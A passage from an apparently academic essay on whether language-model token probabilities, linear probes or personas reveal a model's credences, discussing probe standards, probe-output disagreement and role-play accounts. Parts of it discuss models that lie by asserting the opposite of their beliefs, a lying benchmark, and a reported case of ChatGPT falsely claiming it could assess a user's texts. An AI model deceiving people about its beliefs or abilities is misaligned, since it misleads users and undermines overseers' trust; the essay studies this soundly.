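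The token probability is unlikely to be such a state. The network computes it in the last step, too late to guide the processing that led to the answer. The sampling software then draws one token and passes only that token back, so the network never receives the 0.74 as an input. On a representational account, the probability is therefore an effect of the credence, if there is one, and can be evidence of it in the way a person's tone of voice can. The system built by Yao and colleagues is an exception because it feeds the whole mixture back into the network.

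### Probes and the standards for them

If a credence is an internal state, a researcher can try to read it from the network directly. The usual tool is a probe. To train one, the researcher gives the network thousands of statements that she knows to be true or false, and records the vector $h$ at the last token of each, in a chosen layer. She then fits a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

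$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. This is a linear probe, the simplest common design. The probe never has access to the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim.

A probe can easily pick up something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The first, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions the model can be expected to know, since beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly thought that an interpreter has to start by assuming that a speaker is usually right about obvious things.

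A probe's accuracy doesn't show that it tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test questions. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built accurate probes using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

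Coherence requires the readings to roughly obey the laws of probability, to stay the same when someone rephrases a statement, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". But many things besides belief are coherent. For example, a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe might pass the test as well as one that tracks what the model believes.

Uniformity requires the same probe to work in every subject, so a probe that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would not meet this requirement. Finally, the network has to *use* the representation to produce its output. Researchers can investigate this by changing the network's activity and observing how its output changes.

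These standards are for internal representations, but they are also useful for judging the assent ratio. The ratio's accuracy varies with the model and the training. Qwen's negation results clearly failed the coherence standard. The ratio would meet the uniformity standard only if one temperature corrected it in every subject. It fails the use standard in any ordinary model, for the reason given above.

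Even a probe that met all four standards might not measure credence. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict truth better than chance by detecting desires, if the model's desires were stronger for true propositions. A belief-like state might also be all-or-nothing, in which case the probe's 0.74 would measure its own uncertainty about which state the network was in. The use standard helps with both problems. If the state is a credence, raising it slightly should make the model accept a few more bets on the claim, while a desire for the claim to be true should affect what the model tries to bring about.

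Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network partly because they think a model's behaviour offers too little evidence of what it believes. They note that a model can't collect winnings from a bet and may not have any preferences. Smolin and Wilder have since weakened this argument by finding that capable models made orderly choices when the only reward was imaginary points.

### When a probe and the output disagree

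A language model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" may give "yes" a high probability while a probe of its internal activity rates "no" as more likely. One interpretation is that the model knows the answer and is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this interpretation fits by comparing linear probes with token probabilities in two older pretrained models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. For two of the sets, the paper rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false" to sum to 1, much as the Yes-No approximation does.

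| Accuracy of GPT-J | Token probabilities | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were more accurate throughout and better calibrated. But cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Most disagreements arose because one of the two was uncertain. Liu and colleagues call it confabulation when the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In other cases, each method did better on different questions. That explains why a weighted average of their probabilities beat both on SciQ, and it suggests that the output draws on information the probe misses.

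Part of the probe's advantage also came from training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers of the same kind, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. They also used a single prompt for each experiment and expect that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK, where GPT-J's token probabilities did no better than chance.

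The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. Hofweber and colleagues compare this to tracks in the snow, which can teach a person about the local wildlife although the snow itself has no knowledge of it. A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract the information, but Liu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the network relies on it.

Suppose a probe gives a claim 0.1 while the assent ratio is 0.8. A researcher could alter the network's activity in the direction that raises the probe's reading and see whether the model's answers and bets change. If neither changes, the probe has probably found information that the model carries but doesn't use. If both change, the probe and the ratio depend on a common state, and something else must be raising the ratio. If the bets change but the answer doesn't, the model seems to have a credence that guides what it does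 but not what it says, and the ratio is a bad measure of that credence. Kumaran and colleagues' intervention on Gemma came close to this test, but they derived it from confident and unconfident answers rather than from true and false statements.

### Taking "yes" at its word

Hofweber and colleagues describe the assent ratio as a measure of *revealed* belief, because it relies on how the model responds to questions. They acknowledge that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie, by which they mean asserting the opposite of what it believes.

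Even a simple case shows how badly it can fail. Suppose that an honest model's ratio would equal its credence $c$, and that the model reverses its answer with probability $\lambda$. The ratio becomes

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,(1-c)$$

If the credence $c$ is 0.9 and the model reverses its answer 80% of the time ($\lambda = 0.8$), the ratio is 0.26. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio is 0.5 whatever the credence is. Nobody can recover $c$ without knowing $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ can't be determined from the token probabilities alone.

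The concession creates a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If the ratio *defined* a model's credence, a model with a ratio of 0.26 would have a credence of 0.26, and its usual answer could not be a lie. They recognize that a model can lie only if it can have beliefs independent of the text it produces, and they say it is unclear whether it can. But anyone who accepts that a model could lie, even in principle, has to treat the ratio as a measurement of something else, and that measurement is accurate only if the model is sincere. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of whether models lie, explicitly assumes that researchers can find out what a model believes and compare it with what the model says.

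A model's "Yes" can be sincere or insincere only if it is an assertion, and it may not be one. Someone who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet, or says a line in a play, produces a meaningful sentence without vouching for it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view on which all of a model's output is similar. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a photocopier or a printing press, and its text inherits its meaning from the human text it learned from. They defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences, but raise a separate problem about how a model's text could refer to something new. If the view is right, the probability of "Yes" may be evidence of what people have written, but it is neither the model's credence nor evidence of one.

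A sentence can also have its ordinary meaning when its producer can't do what it says. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT assured a user named Guinzburg that it could assess her writing, although it had not retrieved the texts. The words misled because they had their ordinary meaning. By the same reasoning, a model's "Yes" can mean that Fincher directed the film even if the model has no belief that he did.

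Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether models understand the link between assertion and belief. The paradox concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but nobody can sensibly assert. They asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when a fictional speaker, Robin, said them. The answers were mostly no when Robin was asserting the sentence. When she was reading its first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

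So these models distinguish an assertion from words that someone merely reads out. The study didn't test whether a model's own "Yes" is an assertion, since the models were judging Robin. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox rather than reasoning about what a speaker would say. A direct test might be to ask a model whether Fincher directed Fight Club and then whether it believes its answer. But developers may have trained the model to deny having beliefs, so a "No" to the second question would be hard to interpret.

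### The network, the conversation or the character

Shanahan's later work gives a different reason to doubt that "Yes" expresses what the network believes. In 2023, he and two co-authors proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. The network continues a text in which a character is speaking, and the character's confident "Yes" is part of the performance. An actor playing Othello says that Desdemona is unfaithful without believing it. On this account, the token probability describes at most how sure the character would be, and is neither the network's credence nor much evidence of it.

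An invented example shows how much the choice of character can matter. Suppose a network can continue a text as an informed speaker, who answers "Yes" to the question about Fincher with probability 0.95, or as a misinformed speaker, who answers "Yes" with probability 0.20. Both otherwise answer "No". The prompt changes only how likely each speaker is.

| Persona in the prompt | Probability of the informed speaker | Assent ratio |
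|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| A film historian | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| A contestant who gets film questions wrong | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The network has the same weights and the same information about Fincher in all three rows. Someone who takes the ratio to be the network's credence would have to say that a sentence about a quiz contestant changed its credence about the film.

A language model answers as some character even when the prompt doesn't specify a persona. Post-training teaches a chatbot to answer as a particular assistant, so an ordinary question gets that assistant's answer. A pretrained model has no default character and has to infer from the prompt what sort of speaker is likely.

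Smolin and Wilder list three things a model's beliefs could belong to: the network with its weights, a single instance (the network together with the text of one conversation), and the network while it adopts a particular persona. Their experiment with several stretches of reasoning per case compares the first two. The reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If it had made no difference, there would be no need to attribute beliefs to separate instances. They conclude that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes worth distinguishing one instance's beliefs from the model's.

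The figure of one half may exaggerate how much instances differ, because it leaves out the differences between cases. Suppose a model's average probability of kidney disease varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.25, while its answers about any one patient vary with a standard deviation of 0.08. If half of the variance within a patient comes from the reasoning, the reasoning accounts for only 5% of the total. Almost all the rest would depend on the patient and the weights, so ascribing the belief to the model would be nearly right. For a single patient, though, the difference between instances could still change the decision about whether to screen.

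An assent ratio measured in a new conversation, without reasoning, doesn't vary in this way. It depends only on the weights and the prompt, which makes it a natural candidate for a credence of the network itself. But the prompt includes any persona the model is given, and Smolin and Wilder did not test personas. It would be easy to adapt their design by replacing the stretches of reasoning with personas. One could tell a model to answer as the hopeless contestant, and then offer it a bet on whether Fincher directed the film. If it bets as though the probability were 0.24, the character's doubts extend to its choices, and an interpretationist would have a reason to ascribe a credence to the character. If it bets as though the probability were 0.95, it is only saying what the contestant would say.

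Yao and colleagues gave personas to copies of one network, for example by telling a copy to be skeptical and try to rule out wrong options. In a problem about whether a graph was connected, three copies settled on "yes" and one on "no". The copies shared one set of weights, but each had received different information about the graph. That information, rather than the personas, may explain why they seemed to hold different opinions.

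### Unsure of the answer, or of the speaker

A ratio of 0.5 can arise because the network is continuing a speaker who has no idea whether Fincher directed the film, or because it gives equal weight to two possible speakers, one sure that he did and one sure that he didn't. Only the unsure speaker has a credence of 0.5. In the second case, the ratio reflects how probable each speaker is, so it would change with any clue to the speaker's identity, even one that had nothing to do with Fincher.

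One way to tell the cases apart is to insert an answer and then ask about an unrelated film. Suppose the network is split evenly between an expert, who answers 95% of film questions correctly, and a fool, who gets 95% of them wrong. The researcher inserts "Yes" as the answer to the question about Fincher. That answer is right, so the probability that the speaker is the expert rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The probability of a right answer to the next question is then

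$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

After an inserted "No", it would be only 0.095. For a single speaker who is unsure about both films, the inserted answer should make little difference, because a lucky guess about one film gives almost no information about the other.

The right answer to the next question should be "No", as in "Did Spielberg direct The Shining?" (Kubrick did). If it were "Yes", a habit of repeating "Yes" would produce the same result as uncertainty about who is speaking. When the right answer is "No", that uncertainty should make the network give "No" a higher probability after the inserted "Yes", while a habit of repetition would lower it.

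The test is less informative for a chatbot with a firmly trained character. Such a chatbot may put nearly all its probability on one speaker from the start, so uncertainty about the speaker would have little effect on its ratios. But the ratios could still reflect both the character's manner, such as a reluctance to contradict the user, and how strongly anything in the network favours the claim about Fincher.
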